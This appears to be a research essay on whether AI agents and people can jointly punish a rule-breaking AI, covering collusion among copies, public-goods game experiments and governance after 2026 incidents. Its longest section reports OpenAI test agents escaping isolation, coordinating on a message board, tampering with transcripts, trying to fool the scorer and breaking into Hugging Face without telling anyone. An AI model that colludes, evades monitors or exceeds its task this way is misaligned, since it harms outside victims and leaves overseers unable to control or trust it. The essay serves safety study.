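In the administrators' account, a ruler's need for soldiers and tax collectors restrains him. AI could remove this restraint. A human ruler might replace disloyal officials with obedient software, and an AI system that had escaped control could do the officials' work itself.

*Liberty by Design* is mainly about human rulers. It predicts that governments and companies will automate themselves, and discusses how people will influence these institutions once they are "no longer the force powering them". Clerks who deliberately lose files and soldiers who deliberately walk slowly, as in Seoul during martial law in 2024, provide a safeguard that no statute mentions. The paper's shorter edition argues that new laws won't be enough to replace such safeguards, because an executive with superintelligent help would be too strong for laws to restrain. It proposes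 that the legislature and the courts use AI as well, so that their oversight can keep up.

*How to Make the Future Better*, from the institute Forethought, similarly recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers, that the models follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that even senior executives have limited access to them. A model trained to do this might be more dependable than an official who fears for their job and family. But it can refuse only what it recognises as unlawful, and whoever controls its training may be able to train it not to refuse.

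An AI system acting for itself could copy itself, an advantage no human ruler has had. Myerson's leader let his captains depose him because they wouldn't otherwise have fought for him. A system that could run 10,000 copies of itself would already have an army, and if the copies all wanted the same thing, it wouldn't have to persuade them that it would keep its promises. Yudkowsky and Soares count instances that work towards the same end as parts of one AI. Salib and Goldstein agree that copies with identical goals are best described as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. They would deny AI systems any right to reproduce without oversight, because AIs could soon outnumber humans and the incentive to trade could disappear.

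A system that can copy itself would still depend on people, as rulers once depended on their administrators, for as long as people build the chips and run the power stations that each copy needs. The copies' goals may also diverge if they go on learning in different places, so a system that made thousands of them would run some risk of creating rivals. Both limits may be temporary, since robots could take over the power stations, and a system that foresaw the divergence could stop its copies from learning anything that might change their goals.

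### Ten systems and one breach

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the number of different models matters. Suppose ten AI systems could help stop another that has broken the rules, and seven of them must act to stop it. The violator succeeds if it can get four of the ten to stand aside.

| How the ten systems decide | Chance of stopping the breach if each resists with probability 0.8 | Chance if each resists with probability 0.4 |
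|---|---|---|
| All ten decide independently | 88% | 5% |
| Five models with two copies each | 74% | 9% |
| Two models with five copies each | 64% | 16% |
| One model with ten copies | 80% | 40% |

If all ten systems decide independently, doubling each one's probability of resisting raises the chance of success from 5 to 88 per cent. A clear public rule that made each system somewhat more confident that the others would resist could therefore greatly improve the chance of success. In practice, their decisions would seldom be independent, because each has a reason to resist only if it expects at least six others to resist too.

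Copies of one model aren't always worse than a mix of models. If most systems are reluctant to resist, ten copies of one model stop the breach 40 per cent of the time, because they all act alike and never fall one or two short of the number needed. With two models the chance is only 16 per cent, since both have to resist. So people who buy from two suppliers for safety may get less protection against a breach than they expect, unless either supplier's systems can stop it alone.

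But copies are easier to win over, because an argument or a bribe that works on one of the ten will probably work on the rest. A violator that needs four independent systems to stand aside may have to make each a different offer, and any of them might report it. The figures in the last row are also far too high if the violator is a copy of the same model, since whatever led it to break the rules may well lead the other ten to help it.

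An 88 per cent chance of failure may not be enough either. It would easily deter the ruler in the resistance game, since an even chance was enough to hold him back. But a system that valued success ten times as much as continued obedience would hold back only if its chance of failure was at least 90 per cent. The threat of joint punishment is therefore most promising against ordinary breaches, such as stealing from a customer or filing a false report, and least promising when a single breach could free the system from the rules for good.

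### What the disagreement depends on

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights won't restrain a system with nothing to fear and nothing to gain from people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it possible that AI systems will respect one another's property. They differ mostly about how soon AI systems will be able to trust each other and manage without people.

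The answer depends partly on how AI systems behave towards one another. If they usually report or block a system that breaks the rules, even when they could gain by helping it, the comparison with warring sociopaths who join forces looks less convincing. If they shield one another without being told to, using more AI systems as guards will also increase the number of potential conspirators. Experiments and real incidents with AI agents can already provide some evidence.

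The threat of joint punishment also depends on whether people can still agree that an AI system has broken the rules, and then act. An AI system that reports a violator achieves little if the company disputes the report, the government waits for the company, and customers can't work without the product. But if people can quickly cut off a system's chips and power, they don't have to rely entirely on the loyalty of other AI systems, and a system deciding whether to join a violator must also consider what people might do.

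## Do AI agents report or punish one another?

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and send messages, and it may take thousands of steps without a person approving each one. Agents can hold one another to rules only if some of them punish or report rule-breakers when doing nothing would be easier. Researchers have used games played for tokens to test whether agents do this. A large incident at OpenAI in July 2026 also showed what agents did when nobody had set out to test this behavior.

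Most of the experiments use a public-goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing.

In some versions, players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. This is an easier test than the resistance game in one way, because a free rider harms all the other players and doesn't pay any of them to stand aside. But since punishing uses their own tokens, each player would still rather someone else did it, as with the tenants in the 200-flat building.

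### Choosing a group with punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't. It then received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its group's pot, which was worth 1.6 times what the members put in. After seeing the contributions, agents in the first group had another 20 tokens they could spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3.

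Punishment could easily have deterred agents from keeping their tokens. If all seven agents were in the group with sanctions, an agent that kept its 20 tokens would be about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them, but it would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token on punishing it. Rewards would cost more to have the same effect, because the other six would have to pay each contributor about 15 tokens between them in every round, while punishment costs them nothing as long as everyone contributes.

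In each run, all seven agents used the same model. The table compares them with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. A free rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% by the end | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
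| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 |

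The last five rows show *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models often fail to sustain cooperation, and o1-mini is the clearest case. It usually chose the group without sanctions and contributed little. In one explanation, it wrote that the group had no way to enforce cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing. This is the standard free-rider argument, and it is correct if only the agent's own tokens count.

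The pattern doesn't hold for every reasoning model. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. At low effort, it usually avoided that group but still seldom free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, while the other figures are averages of five runs.

All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people did the opposite. GPT-4o practically never punished anyone, yet none of its agents free-rode, so actual punishment can't have kept them contributing. They may have been wary of a punishment that never came, or training may have inclined them to contribute. Which explanation is right would matter if a selfish agent joined them, because it could soon learn that nobody punished. The experiment never mixed models, so it can't show how seven cooperative agents would treat a free rider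 running on a different model.

The agents also couldn't build reputations. They couldn't talk, and the experimenters changed their labels every round, so an agent could punish another for what it had just done but couldn't recognise that agent in later rounds. Weingast's trigger strategies depend on players remembering who helped. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the newest ones may play differently.

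### Punishing the wrong player

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had open models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a public-goods game. The models ranged from a very small one to one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four agents played ten rounds, and each agent received 20 tokens per round. Each token an agent put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player. In one condition, the agents could punish one another after seeing the contributions.

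Teo describes the punishment arrangement as inert and reports that agents targeted contributors. Some people also did this in the human experiments that Topaz cites. Punishing contributors undermines deterrence. In this game, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. If free riders lose 15 tokens to punishment and contributors lose none, a player does better by contributing. But if contributors lose 5 on average, free riders lose only 10 more than contributors do, which is less than the 12 they gain.

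The same study tested whether agents take the future into account, as trigger strategies require. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known last round. The theory of repeated games predicts higher contributions in open-ended games. But when Teo told the model that it had reached the last round, it nearly always kept contributing as before. Teo concludes that the model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and didn't work out what reaching the last round implied.

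The larger models responded to what others did. When Teo told the largest model the other players' average contribution, it gave roughly 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. In actual play, however, the models' contributions stayed level or rose slowly, while those of the human comparison group fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

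This is a working draft by a single researcher about one family of fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about the most capable agents. Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models in 38 games in which models did stop cooperating in the last round. Cooperation rates in that benchmark varied 48-fold between models, so an average across AI agents would mean little.

The wording of the instructions seems to matter less than the choice of model, but it has some effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried a story-like version of their instructions on Llama and o1-mini, and each model behaved much as it had with the original version. In Teo's experiment, calling the game competitive had no clear effect overall, but it made the larger models contribute less and the smaller ones more.

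### The rules agents wrote for themselves

In those games the experimenters decided whether punishment was available. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let agents make their own rules. They put six agents, all running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, into one of three games: a public-goods game, a trading game, or a game in which two teams gathered materials on a grid and could attack or rob each other. Every ten turns, a program called the overseer removed the poorest agent in the public-goods game, or the agent that had achieved least in the other two.

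In ten runs of each game, the agents began without rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two rule changes, and a majority vote decided whether to adopt them. In other runs, the agents played under rules that a search program had written beforehand. The program used the same model to draft sets of rules, tested them in simulated games and kept those that scored best. A third set of runs had no rules at all.

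Agents wrote rules in 30 runs but never proposed that members punish one another at their own expense. They wrote many penalties, such as a cut in an agent's share of resources, but left the overseer or the game's software to impose them. Roughly half the runs had such penalties according to the paper's text, but 29 of the 30 did according to its run-by-run list.

Nothing in the game carried out these penalties, so the rules were what Madison called "parchment barriers". For example, one group adopted a rule that players must contribute at least 1 per cent of their wealth each round and that any shortfall would be deducted "automatically". As Niranjani and colleagues acknowledge, no part of the simulation deducted anything, so the agents read the rule and decided whether to comply.

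The search program's rules for the public-goods game were much blunter. Every player was to contribute all 10 of its tokens, announce each round that it would do so, and spend one token punishing a player that had contributed less in the previous round. A punishment token took 3 tokens from its target. With the pot multiplied by 1.5, a lone free rider earned 22.5 tokens instead of 15, a gain of 7.5. At least three of the other five players had to punish it to wipe out that gain, since three would take 9 tokens and two only 6.

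Niranjani and colleagues scored each run on how productive the agents were, how many survived and how little conflict there was. The highest possible score was about 0.6.

| Game | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
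| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the rules with punishment did best. But agents under these rules spent almost nothing on punishing, because almost all of them contributed almost everything. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make them contribute, or they may have contributed because their instructions told them to. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no runs with the contribution rule but without the punishment rule.

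The second row gives some reason to suspect that the agents were just obeying the rules. In that version the pot shrank what players put in, so everyone would have earned more by keeping their tokens. But the search had designed its rules for the other version, and the agents kept contributing in full. The groups that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and did better. If fear of punishment did keep the agents contributing, the rule would be self-enforcing but harmful, which the coordination theory allows.

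On the grid, the rules from the search told agents never to attack or steal unless someone had attacked them first, and the agents never did either. Groups with their own rules averaged 1.6 attacks or thefts a run, and groups without rules averaged 2.7. Niranjani and colleagues think the threat of retaliation deterred the agents, but an instruction not to attack would explain the result just as well.

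The paper attributes the missing punishment rules to a self-governing group's reluctance to penalise its own members. That is plausible, but the agents and the search program also had different instructions. The search program's instructions listed punishment among the available moves and explained why free-riding is advantageous. Another prompt, used to judge the draft rules, asked whether they used punishment strategically. The prompt for agents to propose rules, as printed in the paper, didn't mention punishment, although their instructions for playing the game did.

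The result also rests mainly on ten of the 30 runs, all from one game with one model, because only the public-goods game had a move designed for punishing. On the grid, an agent would have had to use theft or attack as a penalty, and in the trading game it could do little more than refuse to deal. The runs do show that agents can write long, careful rules about penalties without asking who will impose them.

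### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep them apart, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

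Each agent had to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. In perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, the flaw couldn't be used to break in, so the task was impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered other agents. One started a message board on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

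The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They believed, wrongly, that the scoring program would read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they tried to fool it. They targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as also wanting to help other agents.

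About a fifth of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and more than 90 per cent were soon afterwards. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The expectation that others will go along, which in Hume's account helps keep a tyrant in power, helped the breach spread among the agents.

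A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. A second worried about the ethics of using a stolen key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, but it kept exploring the company's systems.

### Did any agent tell a person?

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 agents' records for any attempt to warn people about hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity by other agents. The search flagged ten cases, but some were false positives. Only three to six of the agents had actually considered alerting someone, and none did.

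Three reasons appeared in those few cases. One agent thought about reporting some exposed passwords but decided that this wasn't its task. Others saw no way to report because the conversation had no user to tell. Some treated the message board itself as the proper authority, and one of them posted an urgent call there for containment after finding a private key in some records.

Having no one to tell partly excuses the agents for not reporting. But they had spent days finding ways around obstacles, and many had reached the open internet, yet none of those that saw no way to report looked for one. However, an agent that wrote to strangers from inside a sealed test would also have been exceeding its instructions, so a cautious agent might have kept quiet for that reason.

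None of the 1,200 agents made a report, but they didn't decide independently. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal OpenAI model, nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were reading one another's messages. Their silence was therefore closer to one decision repeated many times, so it can't show that each agent had less than about a 0.25 per cent chance of reporting, as 1,200 independent decisions would suggest.

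Training may have contributed too. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent that saw a confident request on the board may have taken it for a legitimate instruction. The investigation didn't cover how the training had worked, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the agents' silence was due to training.

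The evidence about reporting also has a weakness. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked its work and found errors. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. It is quite possible that they missed a few agents that raised the alarm, but it is hard to see how they could have missed hundreds.

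The incident shows that these agents didn't volunteer information about one another, but not whether they would have lied to protect one another if someone had asked. They clearly colluded by helping one another to cheat, and they worked hard to get past automated checks and to make false entries in their own records. But the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents planning to hide anything from people, and the record-tampering they saw was aimed at the scoring program.

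### The rules the agents did keep

Within days, the agents had developed several rules of their own for sharing equipment and dividing up work. An agent could post a "hold" to stop others from changing something, claim to be a project's owner, or announce a plan and wait for a veto.

These rules sometimes worked well. One team was relying on a file that belonged to agent B. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore the file because only B was supposed to do that. D recalled what a teammate had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later came back and thanked D. But in another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes, heard none and went ahead.

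One agent even vetoed another's plan because it would amount to manipulating a real person. The agent proposing it had gained access to an email account and asked on the board whether to write to the owner of a private data set to request access. It dropped the plan after the veto. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected had also found the log-in details used to start the attack on Hugging Face.

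This is the most encouraging episode in the incident, because one agent persuaded another to respect a limit that protected someone outside the group. But the same agents were breaking into a company's computers at the time. They enforced the limits they recognised among themselves, but almost none of them defended the limit OpenAI had set, which was to stay within the task.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Agents also pressured one another to go through with these experiments. When one that had agreed tried to delay, another urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that it had little left to lose and the result would save hundreds. The agent that had tried to delay appears to have gone ahead. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents benefiting from others' work without contributing,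 even though an agent could have done well that way.

This is very different from o1-mini's behaviour in the public-goods game. The models were different, but so was the situation, because the agents on the board could talk, recognise one another by name and see that they all wanted the same thing. They were willing to give up their own chance of success to help the group cheat, which suggests that unwillingness to bear a loss for others isn't the main obstacle to getting agents to enforce rules. Such agents could presumably make the same sacrifice for a rule if they regarded it as the group's own.

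On a small scale, the message board resembles the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares fear AIs could make among themselves, leaving people out. It had public conventions, appeals to precedent and pressure on agents that broke a promise. When some agents impersonated others, at least 19 agents began signing their messages so that the rest could check who had written them. The method was imperfect, since at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it. It also fell far short of letting agents inspect each other's minds, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect much more advanced systems to be able to do.

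### Copies with a common aim, and rivals

The argument that AI systems might jointly punish a breach applies to rivals, each of which resists because it fears being the next victim. The agents on the board had no such fear, because if one of them got a false pass from the scorer, the others lost nothing and might learn how to get one too. In the resistance game's terms, the agents were all beneficiaries, and the victims, Hugging Face and OpenAI, had no voice on the board.

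The agents sometimes came into conflict. One discovered that somebody had changed its files despite a hold, and suspected a reckless or malicious agent. It decided to restore the files and post a veto. So even a wronged agent looked for a remedy on the board rather than from people. But the two agents were collaborators, and calling in a person would probably have ended the project for both of them.

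An experiment could come closer to Weingast's theory by letting one agent, the ruler, take tokens from a second and give some of them to a third as a bribe. The public-goods games described here don't include such a bribe. Researchers could run the three agents on models from different developers, then on three copies of one model, and see whether the third agent is more likely to stand aside when all three are copies. Drawing on Cason and Mui's work with students, they could also vary, for example, whether the ruler can read the other two agents' messages and whether it can retaliate against the third agent alone.

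Such an experiment should also give the agents a person to report to and make reporting an ordinary part of the task. Researchers could reward accurate reports in some runs and let them lower the reporting agent's score in others. If agents still kept quiet when reporting was easy and rewarded, that would be much stronger evidence of shielding than their silence in July, when most of them had the same aim and no obvious person to tell.

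## Could people agree on punishing an AI and carry it out?

If AI agents rarely report one another, people have to hold them to the rules. Somebody has to notice a breach, and enough people have to agree that it is one. They then have to act together and accept whatever they lose by punishing the AI. The events of 2026 give some evidence about each of these steps.

### Noticing the breach

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The Medicare dates below come from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The July dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

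| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knows its agents did it | 20 July | 12 August at the latest |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Delay before the victim hears | 7 days after the attack ended | 83 days |

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems and had told law enforcement, but didn't know who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers only on 20 July, when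 it contacted Hugging Face about stolen log-in details.

These agents can do a lot in a week. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At that pace, agents could take nearly 50,000 more in a week. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, before the company had made the connection.

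OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test that were using a software server as a message board. The staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the server crashed, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company closed the routes they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way out. The alarms worked, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see how much the agents' messages to one another mattered.

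The Medicare delay had a different cause. OpenAI found the breach only after 54 days, when it went back over billions of agent runs. It then spent 29 days checking the facts before it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at the Australian agency opened the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have warned people sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

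So only the company that had caused the Medicare breach could report it. European Union regulators have a similar problem. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that companies had reported incidents to her officials, but that she lacked an overall picture because the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. She had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

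Searching harder does help uncover unauthorised activity. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about such activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But searches depend on accurate records. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in the July incident, agents altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that outside investigators examined. METR and Redwood Research later found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations hadn't verified this.

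### Agreeing that it is one

It was clear without a treaty that breaking into Hugging Face was wrong, and OpenAI accepted responsibility. It is harder to agree about a model that could do something terrible but hasn't, or one that a company uses only internally.

A *red line* for AI is a limit that governments or developers agree in advance nobody may cross. In September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign, has found agreement in its workshops that six areas need red lines: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and autonomous weapons.

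A well-known red line could work as a focal rule. If everyone expected governments to act when an AI system copied itself onto outside machines, each government would have less reason to fear acting alone. But the six areas of concern are not yet rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that negotiators would struggle to find national rules to build on in the areas where the harm could be worst. The twenty jurisdictions mostly regulate how people use AI, while the international debate is mostly about what models can do.

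Outsiders could agree more easily that a system had crossed some of the lines below than others. Some of these lines are proposals from 2026, and some are simplified examples.

| Possible line | Is a breach clear? | Who could see it? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system may enter another organisation's computers without permission | Usually | The victim and the developer |
| No AI system may run on machines outside its developer's control | Usually | Whoever finds the copy |
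| No company may use a new model to improve its AI's abilities for 14 days after training | Mostly | People inside the company |
| No model may be able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon | Only after tests, and experts may dispute them | Testers with access to the model |
| No model may be smarter than humans by more than a set amount | No, without an agreed measure | Testers with access to the model |

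The 14-day rule comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The cap on intelligence comes from OpenAI's leaders, who would raise it as safety methods improve. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) compares the two plans. A longer Chinese version, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, explains that OpenAI proposes to measure intelligence by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate the score differently, so two governments could look at two companies' figures and disagree about which had reached the cap.

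Making a red line clearer may also make it less useful. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One said that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A ban on AI systems that improve themselves addresses a central fear, but ordinary software tools already help to improve AI code, so people could argue about what counts as self-improvement. A ban on breaking into other people's computers is much easier to apply but would not cover a system that gained power lawfully.

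A system may also cross a line before anyone can verify that it has. A model can acquire a dangerous ability during training without anyone intending it or testing for it until later. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a compulsory test before sale would not have covered it. Amodei's plan would shorten the delay by requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally.

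Another remedy is to set the line well below the dangerous level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ability doubles every four months and that testing a model and agreeing on the result takes two months. The ability grows by about 41 per cent in that time, so the line has to sit about 29 per cent below the level people fear. If testing and agreement take eight months, the line has to sit at a quarter of that level. Several of the interviewed researchers' doubts apply here, because an early line may block useful work and tempt people to ignore it. Delay matters less for lines about what a system does, because people can still respond to a break-in a week later, unless it gave the system enough power to resist them.

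Even when a law is already in force, people can disagree about whether it was broken. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Some lawyers say it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A court could settle the question, but until one does, a developer can dispute whether it broke the law as well as the penalty.

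A limit that exists only in a private understanding is weaker still. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so other governments and the officers who would have to apply the limit have no text to cite.

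### Acting alone and acting together

A developer can act against its own system without anyone's agreement. OpenAI did this several times in 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety. It paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

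Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no incident had caused this delay and that the company wanted better safeguards first.

These decisions show that developers will sometimes give up time and money when they see a danger. But the company itself usually judges whether there is a danger, how long to stop and whether the problem is solved. Joint measures could let others make some of those judgments.

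| Joint measure in 2026 | Who takes part | What it provides for after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies | Nothing directly; it asks the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | The European Commission | Questions to the developer, then possibly an investigation and enforcement |
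| White House Accord | The US government and six companies | Outside auditors and a board committee check compliance, with no legal penalty |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments | One government can warn the other |

The July letter matters partly because of who signed it. Platformer lists Amodei, Pachocki and senior scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta. The letter let each of them learn that their rivals also wanted a slowdown, which is useful to anyone who would stop only if the others did. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September. But none of them promised to stop on a particular day or said what it would do if another carried on.

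Such a promise between rival companies might break the law. Competition authorities could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem. Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply, and he wants the government to be able to block training or a release. OpenAI's November proposal doesn't specify what role the government should play or what should happen to a company that exceeds the cap.

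The White House Accord, signed on 29 September, is voluntary. On 3 December its signatories agreed to appoint external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. For now, a signatory that misses a deadline faces embarrassment at most. But the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) says such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct over time. That could eventually help a court decide that a company had been careless.

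The EU has more power. On 2 August it gained the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and three weeks later it sent its first formal questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow. This careful procedure suits a dispute with a company, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent that takes several actions a minute.

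The US-China channel could help the two governments respond faster to an AI incident, but it doesn't provide for punishment. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that they announced it in September so that they could tell each other about AI incidents. A warning could help one country disconnect a system that had escaped from the other. It could also keep one government from mistaking a runaway system's attack for a deliberate attack by its rival. But the public statements don't commit either government to shutting anything down.

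In November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Research on verifying such an agreement is further along than any agreement on how to respond to a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, surveys ways to detect violations but does not cover enforcement.

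### Those who would lose by punishing

In the resistance game, the beneficiary has to give something up to help the victim. Developers and states that gain from powerful AI models are in a similar position, since they would lose those gains by stopping the models. This comparison is an inference from Weingast's model, and the companies and governments have not described themselves this way.

The game doesn't fit this case perfectly. OpenAI gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face, and its agents attacked its own systems too. It stands to lose future income from its models, which in the game is closer to the loss from challenging the ruler than to a bribe. Both mean that a player must care more about the future for helping to be worthwhile, so the more income a developer has at stake, the more patient it must be before it will help.

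Competition affected this choice at Anthropic, which had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for this is that if the most careful company stops and the others don't, less careful developers will produce the same dangerous models, and the careful company will lose its influence over how people build them. OpenAI's researchers make a similar point when they ask for common rules across the industry.

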